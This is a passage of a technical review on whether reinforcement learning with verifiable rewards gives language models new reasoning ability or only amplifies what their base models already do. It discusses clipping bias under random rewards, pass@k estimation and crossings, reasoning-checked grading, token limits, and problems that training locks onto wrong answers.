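GRPO subtracts the group mean, so random rewards push each behaviour up as often as down. Without some further bias, these pushes should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues found the bias in clipping, a safeguard that applies when a program makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. The program compares a token's new probability with its probability when the model sampled it:

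r = P_new / P_old

A rewarded token stops contributing to the update once *r*, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, goes above 1 + ε. A penalised token stops contributing once *r* falls below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 1% has limits of 1.2% and 0.8%, and its probability can reach both. A token that started at 90% has limits of 108% and 72%. Its probability can't exceed 100%, so clipping can limit decreases but not increases. The net effect favours tokens that were already likely.

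When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps. Individual runs became unstable, and some still improved by chance. The first version of their paper left the exact mechanism open, but their February 2026 revision presents the clipping bias as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing entropy.

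Clipping pushes the model towards whatever it already does most, which is amplification without selection. This helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its most common strategy was also its best. Genetic drift similarly changes allele frequencies by chance, without differences in fitness, but it has no preferred direction.

#### Code or memory?

A rival explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems in pretraining, and reinforcement learning made it recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to such contamination. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards activate memorised shortcuts. It treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, but that criterion would also include any question the model had learned to solve.

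Shao and colleagues' own results give the memory explanation some support. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rewarding answers at random and rewarding wrong answers each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 edition, which appeared too late for any of the models to have seen it in pretraining, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the comparison is rough.

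Both explanations involve something the base model already had. But unlike a memorised answer, a habit of setting problems out as code can help with a new problem.

### Self-reflection before any reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that already showed a fair amount of self-reflection. Many readers had taken self-reflection to be a product of that training, because R1-Zero became well known for an "aha moment" in which it stopped partway through a solution and reconsidered. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the base model 500 mathematics questions, and its answers included phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking". Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed self-reflection. An earlier pilot study, Sea AI Lab's *There May Not be Aha Moment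 in R1-Zero-like Training*, had reached a similar conclusion without testing DeepSeek-V3-Base.

Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model, which fits amplification, but R1-Zero's self-reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Harder questions may prompt more self-reflection, which would hide a benefit to accuracy, but a model can also write "wait" without then making a useful correction. An increase in such phrases is therefore weak evidence that they caused the improvement. Gandhi and colleagues provide more informative evidence because they changed the habits and then measured the effect on accuracy.

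Liu and colleagues also found that the wording around a question can hide a base model's abilities. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five benchmarks with three different prompts, then trained it with each prompt.

| Prompt | Average score before training | Approximate gain on reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 24.2% | 16 points |
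| The question alone | 33.1% | 7 points |

With suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Most of the apparent 32-point gain in the first row came from recovering an ability the model had already shown when given the question alone. Counts of habits probably depend on the prompt too, since a model that never backtracks with one prompt may do so with another.

Longer answers are not good evidence of new habits either. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so long wrong answers receive a smaller penalty per token than short ones. Liu and colleagues showed that this can lengthen wrong answers even when rewards are hardly improving. They found the same division in several open-source PPO implementations, including the one Gandhi and colleagues built their experiments on. Some of the increase in the length of Qwen's Countdown answers may therefore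 be an artefact of this division, although that would not explain the rise in accuracy.

Pretraining also supplies more than habits. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, the same base model that Gandhi and colleagues used, on mathematics questions. The model barely improved, but it gained much more from this training when it was first pretrained further on mathematical text. Much of that text came from FineMath, a collection in which Gandhi and colleagues had found few of the four habits. Mathematical knowledge may matter more on these benchmarks than in Countdown, which needs only simple arithmetic.

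### Did self-correction emerge in Llama without priming?

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, report a result that seems to conflict with the need for priming. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO and gave it no examples of self-correction. In one solution to a geometry problem, the trained model derived a length of zero for a side of a rectangle, wrote that this was impossible, and went back to look for the mistake, eventually reaching the answer 141. They also report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.4% on MATH-500 after training with their full method, compared with 61.8% for a majority vote over several answers from the original model, using the same number of tokens. But the full method can begin with fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, including backtracking, so the score doesn't show what PPO achieves without them.

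In the run without examples, the model earned a reward for correct answers and a smaller one for writing more intermediate steps, whether or not the answer was right. Training could therefore favour some attempts over others even when a whole group failed. With this extra reward, backtracking, self-correction or similar behaviour appeared in all the models that Ye and colleagues trained, on both mathematics and programming. With the reward for correctness alone, it appeared only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and only on mathematics. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Qwen needs less help than Llama.

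The starting model probably already corrected itself sometimes. It was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it was not strictly a base model. Ye and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if the model doesn't show it in ordinary step-by-step answers without special prompting. They acknowledge that backtracking and self-correction are implicitly present in pretraining data, though less common than straightforward reasoning. Under their definition, a habit the model already had but rarely showed could still count as emergent. Showing that training created the habit would require sampling the starting model many thousands of times and looking for it.

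The result still weakens the claim that a model must have these habits at a noticeable rate before reinforcement learning can help, since changing the reward was apparently enough for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The result doesn't contradict the failure of the placeholder chains, because the model learned to write filler from those chains, while under the length reward it wrote its own text and received a larger reward when that text led to a correct answer.

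### How far do the Countdown results carry?

Gandhi and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that the habits caused Llama's improvement on Countdown, but much weaker evidence that such habits are necessary in general. The main experiments used two models of the same size, both from 2024. They tested reinforcement learning only on Countdown, where backtracking is obviously useful because the puzzle requires searching through combinations. In a task that depends on knowing a theorem or a programming library, a different habit might matter more, or none might. Gandhi and colleagues expect the useful habits to vary with the task.

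Studies at other scales each support a different part of the broader pattern. One pretraining style took over during reinforcement learning in models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Pre-existing code reasoning had strong effects at 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base, with 685 billion, reflected on its answers before any reinforcement learning. None of these studies repeated the priming experiment on a large model. A large base model may already use checking and backtracking often enough for priming to add little, but Llama-3.1-70B's limited backtracking suggests that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

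Priming also complicates the idea that standing variation is fixed. Priming Llama with a thousand examples, many of them with wrong answers, was enough to change what it could gain from the same rewards. Developers can therefore add to the variation with few examples before reinforcement learning begins, and the same method could in principle seed behaviour that nobody wants. Inserting a word such as "Wait" while the model is writing can also prompt it to recheck its work, with no training at all. A failed training run may therefore reflect how often the model sampled a useful habit, under one prompt and one reward, more than what the model could learn.

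## Does the base model catch up when it is given many attempts?

A base model's habits affect how much it gains from training, but they don't show whether training lets it solve problems it couldn't solve before. To test this, researchers give the base and trained models hundreds of attempts at each problem and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. One attempt isn't enough, because a higher score may come from problems that the base model already solved occasionally. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of the results. If the trained model leads at one attempt but is level or behind at many, training has mainly shifted probability among answers that the base model already gave. If the trained model solves problems that the base model misses with the same number of attempts,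 training has expanded its ability.

While developing GRPO in 2024, DeepSeek's researchers noticed that training raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested this pattern across many open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that the base model sets an upper limit on the trained one, and much of the later debate concerns this conclusion.

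### How to estimate pass@k

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k needs the true success rate *p*, which nobody knows. Sampling exactly *k* answers gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a very noisy estimate. Yue and colleagues instead sample *n* answers, where *n* is at least *k*, count the *c* correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* answers that contain no correct one.

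Suppose the model gives four answers, one of which is correct, and k = 2. Three of the six possible pairs leave out the correct answer, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the simpler formula would give 43.75%. The simpler formula is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value.

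When *k* equals *n*, there are no extra samples to average over, so the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Yue and colleagues set *n* to the largest *k* on each curve, so the estimate for any single problem is noisiest at the right-hand end, where the base model tends to overtake the trained model.

### Where the curves crossed

Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. Other researchers had already trained versions of these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models with high AIME scores. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The largest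 *k* was 128 on most of them and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another American competition. Each base model and its trained version received the same prompt, without worked examples.

The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt, but the base model still overtook it. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern for two programming models and for a model that solves mathematics problems that include pictures, although all three were trained from models that had already been fine-tuned.

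Models solve mostly the same problems before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using six algorithms and 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested the trained models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

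| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 75.2% | 97.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 73.5% | 96.6% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
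| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

These figures are less one-sided than the headline result. Leaving aside the longer GRPO run, the base model at 256 attempts trails all six algorithms on MATH-500 and three of the six on Omni-MATH. Nine of the twelve differences across the two benchmarks are a point or less, so the base model has caught up with the trained models but has not clearly overtaken them. The clearest loss came with longer GRPO training, between steps 150 and 450, when the score on held-out Omni-MATH problems rose by 3.2 points at one attempt but fell by 4.4 points at 256. Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same period, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new problems.

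### Is the base model an upper bound?

Yue and colleagues infer that the trained model's reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". They support this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. For two AIME 2024 problems, they took 16 answers from a trained 7-billion-parameter model and calculated their perplexity under the base model. The values matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the trained model was writing the kind of text that the base model tends to write.

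The perplexity result comes from only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. If an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive step that the base model would take once in a million times, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The result is therefore consistent with an upper bound but is weak evidence for one.

The base model did not catch up with a model trained by distillation, which means learning from a stronger model's written solutions. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same model after training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every *k* they tested, which shows that the test can detect added ability.

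However, the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning models had different training data. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single dataset in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of written solutions) and by DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO led at one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%. At 256 attempts, fine-tuning reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. But DAPO finished above the base model by one problem on AIME 2024 and two on AIME 2025, so the base model was not a strict upper bound.

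### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A high pass@k may therefore partly reflect luck, and a base model that gives varied but careless answers could benefit more from this than a trained model that keeps giving the same answer.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base and trained models each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 questions that the base model sometimes guessed without writing any reasoning. Of the remaining hard questions, the base model solved seven,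 with sound reasoning on five of the six they could judge. The trained model solved six, with sound reasoning on four.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, made the same check on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. It uses the same estimator, with the number of attempts that meet both conditions in place of *c*. If 8 of 1,024 attempts reach the right answer but only 2 of them have a correct chain of thought, pass@128 is about 66% and CoT-pass@128 is about 23%.

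A smaller reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, graded every chain three times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one, most or all of the grades to be positive. They also checked some of the grader's decisions on difficult problems by hand. In one example, an AIME question about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square but still got the correct answer, 480.

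Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-32B, which was trained from it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more informative because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The lead was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. They suggest this is because Minerva contains many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's training data had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

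This is good evidence that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score on AIME, but the size of the effect depends on the grader. The grader's instructions listed missing steps as a fault, so it may have rejected some sound but brief solutions. The trained model tends to write fuller reasoning, so this strictness would lower its score less. Grading three times reduces random mistakes but not a consistent bias.

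Guessing also can't easily explain the crossings in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. The evidence there is mixed as well. According to Wen and colleagues, Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron team found that its trained model stayed ahead on a recent version of LiveCodeBench up to 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues later gave the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model and its base model 2,048 attempts each at 131 problems from the same version. The base model solved 84 and the trained model solved 83.

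#### Why would a reward for answers improve the reasoning?

Wen and colleagues offer a short derivation. Let α be the chance that a sound chain leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for an unsound chain, and p_c the share of chains that are sound. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a sound chain is

(1 − p_c)(α − β) / σ

and that of an unsound one is −p_c(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and p_c = 0.2, these come to about +0.97 and −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning whenever it leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does, even though the program checks only the answer.

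The derivation describes selection among chains of thought that the model already samples. This selection is imperfect because an unsound chain that happens to reach the right answer also receives a positive advantage within its group. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions almost perfectly after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

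### Does longer and more varied training help?

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained only briefly and in one subject. The longest run that Yue and colleagues did themselves lasted 450 steps. Wen and colleagues report that the Nvidia team behind ProRL suspected earlier experiments had stopped before the models could really explore. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the ProRL team claims that prolonged training extends what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model.

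*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an Nvidia report, describes the training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The team used about 136,000 examples from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, and training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs. The team periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the model in training. The penalty then no longer pulled the model towards its original behaviour, so the formula for the optimum in terms of the original base model stopped applying to training as a whole. A second version of ProRL reached 3,000 steps.

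Average scores at one attempt rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzles look like the best case for new ability because the base model did so badly on them, though part of the gain came from learning a format. The Nvidia team found that the base model often put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags, even on simple arithmetic. A weak base model left more room for improvement but did not guarantee it. On some harder categories, including certain games and pattern puzzles, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, which the team attributes to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge.

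Wu and colleagues, whose team includes several ProRL researchers, repeated the puzzle comparison with clearer instructions and more forgiving answer extraction. Three patterns appeared:

| Puzzle | At one attempt | At many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring (hard set) | ProRL 96%, base model 12% | Both 100% at 2,048 |
| Counting animals' legs | ProRL 28%, base model 4% | ProRL 30%, base model 40% at 1,024 |
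| Colouring 20-vertex graphs, one-dimensional pattern puzzles and a box-moving task | ProRL ahead | ProRL still ahead at the largest number tested |

The last row is the strongest support for ProRL's claim, since ProRL kept its lead with corrected formatting and very large numbers of attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model can often do the individual steps but rarely combines them into a complete solution, though they did not test this explanation. In mathematics, however, the base model solved 93.3% of AIME 2024 problems with 8,192 attempts at each, while ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems.

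*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. Wu and colleagues observed something closer to the reverse in a 300-step DAPO run. Compared with its starting point, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, it was ahead of its starting point at some intermediate checkpoints and behind at the end. These results show that more steps are not enough by themselves to widen the range, but the run used only one recipe and was a tenth as long as ProRL's, so it doesn't rule out a later recovery.

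*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When pass@256 falls, the model has therefore lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have learned to solve some new ones.

The number of rollouts may matter as much as the number of steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the 3,000-step ProRL model, whose mathematics score had stopped improving. The score levelled off and then fell with 16 rollouts per problem, but rose again with 512. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 40% for a group of 512. According to the *BroRL* analysis, an update can also lower the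 probability of answers missing from the group as a side effect, and this risk shrinks as the group grows. Yue and colleagues had increased the group size only from 8 to 32, which raised pass@k slightly but left the base model ahead when many attempts were allowed. At least some of the apparent ceiling therefore came from the training recipe.

### Who can use one success in 256 attempts?

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k to measure what a model can potentially solve, and they say it does not measure practical usefulness. A correct answer that appears once in 256 attempts is no use to someone who can't recognise it. Majority voting won't select it either, because any wrong answer that appears twice will get more votes.

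A rare correct answer is more useful when it is easy to check. Anyone can verify a graph colouring by looking for neighbouring vertices with the same colour. If the base model's 12% success rate applied equally to every puzzle in the hard set, it could match ProRL's 96% with about 26 attempts per puzzle and a simple checking program. The base model would be slower and use more compute, but it would not be less capable. Tests can check programs in a similar way, although they can miss errors. For an open-ended mathematics question without a known answer, checking may be nearly as hard as solving, and the trained model's advantage is then much larger than it appears from the pass@k curves.

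Zhou argues, by contrast, that repeated attempts are most valuable on problems a model solves only occasionally, because extra samples add little when the first answer is usually right. Training that raises the average score but loses rare solutions can make a model worse for systems that generate many candidates and test them.

### Do these results apply to frontier models?

The models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most research on RLVR stops at that size because of the cost. Developers have also made some comparisons, including those for AceReason-Nemotron and one by DeepSeek in 2024. DeepSeek's covered only one instruction-tuned model and two mathematics benchmarks.

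A frontier model's success on hard mathematics shows what the model can do after all its training, but not how often its base model would have found the same solution in, say, 1,000 attempts. To find out, researchers would have to give both models the same problems and the same number of attempts, which outside researchers can't do when the developer keeps the base model private. The problems would also need to be harder than those in the usual benchmarks, where strong base models have little room to improve. If the developer distils solutions into the model before reinforcement learning, researchers who compare the final model with the original pretrained model would mistake abilities that came from distillation for effects of reinforcement learning.

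## Are the crossings real, and what causes them?

When a base model overtakes its trained version when both get many attempts, the difference is often only a few problems, so it could be due to chance. In Yue and colleagues' AIME 2024 comparison, the trained 7-billion-parameter model lost four problems and gained none. If training were as likely to add a solved problem as to remove one, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tests which published crossings hold up statistically and then looks for their cause.

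### What it takes to establish a crossing

Researchers usually plot one pass@k curve for each model, sometimes with an error bar at each number of attempts. Separate error bars can't establish a crossing because each covers a single point, while a crossing means that the trained model leads at some number of attempts and trails at a larger one. Checking 128 points separately also raises the risk that the trained model will appear to trail at one of them by chance. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence at each point as the number of points grows, but this is much too strict here because neighboring points are hardly separate tests. Pass@100 and pass@101, for example, are calculated from the same answers and are almost equal.

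Yang instead analyses the difference

D(k) = pass@k of the trained model − pass@k of the base model

on the same problems, so that differences in difficulty that affect both models largely cancel out. To estimate how far the curve could move by chance, a program multiplies each problem's deviation from the average difference by a random number, using the same number at every *k*, and repeats this 4,000 times. The simulated curves then rise and fall as a whole, as real ones do. From them Yang calculates a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% confidence. A crossing counts as established only if the whole band is above zero at one number of attempts and below zero at a larger one.

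Yang applied this test to nine public models, using 1,000 mathematics problems and ordinary limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Six of the nine curves visibly crossed zero, but only one model, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the SimpleRL-Zoo recipe, passed the test. Its band fell below zero only from 114 attempts onwards, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it no longer passed after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had analysed this model and three of the others, and those three failed even before the correction.

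The test can easily miss a small crossing, so failing to detect one is not evidence that none exists. In simulations based on ProRL's results, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each established a crossing only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps more than adding answers, because extra answers make the estimate for each problem more precise but don't reduce the variation between problems. For DeepScaleR, another 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from the same base as ProRL, about a million answers would detect a loss 88% of the time if spread over 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time if spread over 1,000. Thirty AIME problems are therefore too few to determine whether there is a crossing, however many attempts each model gets.

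### Answers that run out of room

Evaluators limit the length of answers and count an answer as wrong if it reaches the limit before giving a result. Base models tend to write longer or less disciplined answers, so the limit usually lowers their scores more. Yang compared DeepScaleR with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits.

| Token limit | Base model's answers that hit the limit | DeepScaleR's answers that hit the limit | DeepScaleR's lead at one attempt | Crossing |
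|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible at 27 attempts, but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Established, between 9 and 33 attempts |

Much of the RL model's lead at 8,000 tokens came from the base model reaching the token limit before it finished answering. The short limit also hid the crossing, because extra attempts didn't help the base model when they were cut off.

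A token limit can also put the trained model at a disadvantage. On 542 programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at one attempt, and the test found no crossing. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both trained models did worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64. Between 61% and 82% of the trained models' answers reached that limit, compared with half of the base model's. A pass@k comparison is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the token limit and the share of answers that reached it.

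For a cleaner comparison, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and fixed the method of analysis in advance. Each model got 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Lead over base model, 1 attempt | Lead over base model, 128 attempts | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Established, between 11 and 61 attempts |
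| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Established, between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | None |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | Visible at 15 attempts, but not established |

The remaining truncation doesn't explain the losses of the two smaller models. Their base model still hit the limit in 7.8% of its answers, compared with less than 1% for the trained models, so truncation made it harder for the base model to overtake them.

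Four models are too few to show that size makes the difference, especially since their training also differed. The result for the 7-billion-parameter models holds only up to 128 attempts. Wu and colleagues allowed thousands of attempts and found that both models lost more problems than they gained.

### Equally hard problems, opposite outcomes

Two AIME 2024 problems illustrate the cause Yang proposes. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. When Yang split ProRL's answers into two halves, the problem it solved had 53 and 52 correct answers out of 64, so sampling luck does not explain the difference.

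Across these two problems, the average success rate at one attempt rose from 10.9% to 41%, while the number of problems solved within 128 attempts fell from two to one. Training can therefore raise the average success rate and reduce coverage without generally lowering the success rate on hard problems.

Yang compared 20 pairs of base and trained models (some pairs differed only in the benchmark or the token limit). The success rate before training was not enough to predict the rate after training in any pair. It was enough at the exact optimum described earlier, because every correct answer received the same boost. Yang shows how the prediction fails if training also sharpens the base model's probabilities by raising each one to a power greater than 1.

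Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 10% of the time. If it gives the same wrong answer the other 90% of the time, squaring the probabilities and rescaling them lowers the correct answer to 1.2%. If the other 90% is spread evenly over 90 wrong answers, the same operation raises the correct answer to 53%. The outcome depends on how concentrated the mistakes are. This is an idealised calculation that treats each final answer as a single output, and real training has no explicit squaring step.

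### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed all 128 attempts at 33 problems (3.1%) that the base model had solved at least once. Yang calls these problems "locked". The two models solved only about a dozen problems that the base model had missed. In the other comparisons where the curves crossed, about 2% to 3% of problems were locked. Success rates rose on most other hard problems, and in Yang's fitted model they also rose for the average hard problem.

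Removing the locked problems makes both crossings disappear, but at 128 attempts this is true by definition, because a set with no lost problems can't show a net loss. Yang's control provides better evidence. The crossings remained when Yang removed the same number of the hardest problems that the base model had solved, chosen without looking at the trained model's results. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't identify the problems responsible. Yang also replaced the outcomes at each level of difficulty with their average. ProRL's crossing disappeared, but DeepScaleR's only moved from 23 attempts to 51, so the spread of outcomes explains only part of DeepScaleR's loss.

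Some problems probably appear locked only by chance. If a model's success rate is 1 in 128 and training doesn't change it, the model still has a 37% chance of failing all of another 128 attempts. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, DeepScaleR failed 59% and ProRL failed 44%, which may not be much more than chance would produce. The rest improved by a median factor of seven, but leaving out the failures inflates that figure. To check whether chance was the cause, Yang sampled much more from ProRL on 22 problems it had locked in the 16,000-token test. Thirteen still had no success in 4,352 attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the 22.

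On locked problems, the trained models usually finished their answers and gave a result in the right format. On the competition set, the most common wrong result for a locked problem accounted for 51% to 58% of answers, compared with 32% for similarly hard problems that had not locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. In one example, a trained model found that some regions it was counting overlapped, then wrote that its earlier calculation might be right and returned to 89/125. That answer came up in 125 of 128 attempts, but the correct answer was 179/250.

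Yang also tried to get ProRL to solve nine locked problems by giving it the beginning of a correct solution from the base model. ProRL never reached the right answer when given up to 128 tokens, and it succeeded in 17% of attempts when given 4,096 tokens, which was often nearly the whole solution. The wrong answer evidently doesn't depend only on how the solution begins.

### Five training runs from one base model

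Public models differ in their data, length of training and much else, so Yang also trained five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these had groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts, and the fourth had groups of 4 and a KL penalty ten times weaker. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang then tested all the models on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at each problem and 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

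With one attempt per problem, the GRPO model trained with groups of 8 led the base model by 23 points, and the fine-tuned model led it by 12. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems than the base model did, while the fine-tuned model solved 24 more.

The evidence that the fine-tuned model leads is stronger than the evidence that the GRPO models fall behind. The fine-tuned model's band stayed above zero at every number of attempts, but all four GRPO bands included zero at 4,096 attempts. Yang established a crossing only for the run with groups of 8, somewhere between 95 and 791 attempts. The GRPO runs were also much shorter than the ProRL or DeepScaleR runs.

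GRPO reduced the variety of answers more than fine-tuning did. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.6 after fine-tuning and about four after GRPO. However, the fine-tuned model had learned from solutions written by others, while the GRPO models had only their own rollouts.

### Training on problems that are already solved

Yang identifies which problems a model loses but not which updates cause the loss. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes it to continued training on problems that the model already solves. For a problem with success rate *p*, the benefit to pass@k from a small increase in *p* is the derivative

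d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

At k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is 256 when p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p = 1/8. A model with a success rate of 1/8 has about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of failing 256 times in a row. So if one rollout in a group of eight is correct and the true success rate is about 1/8, more training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can add almost nothing to pass@256.

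One success in eight attempts can come from a true success rate far below 1/8. Even so, if all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected pass@256 after that result would be 99.9%. It would be lower on a set of very hard problems, where tiny success rates are more common.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its success rate on these problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%. On new problems, averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, its success rate with one attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate with 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

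Saturation explains why pass@256 stops rising, but not why it falls. A higher success rate on one problem can't reduce pass@256 for that problem, so training on some problems must hurt performance on others through the shared weights. The researchers attribute this harm to the model's narrowing range of answers, but they don't trace which updates damage which problems.

#### Problems that enter and leave

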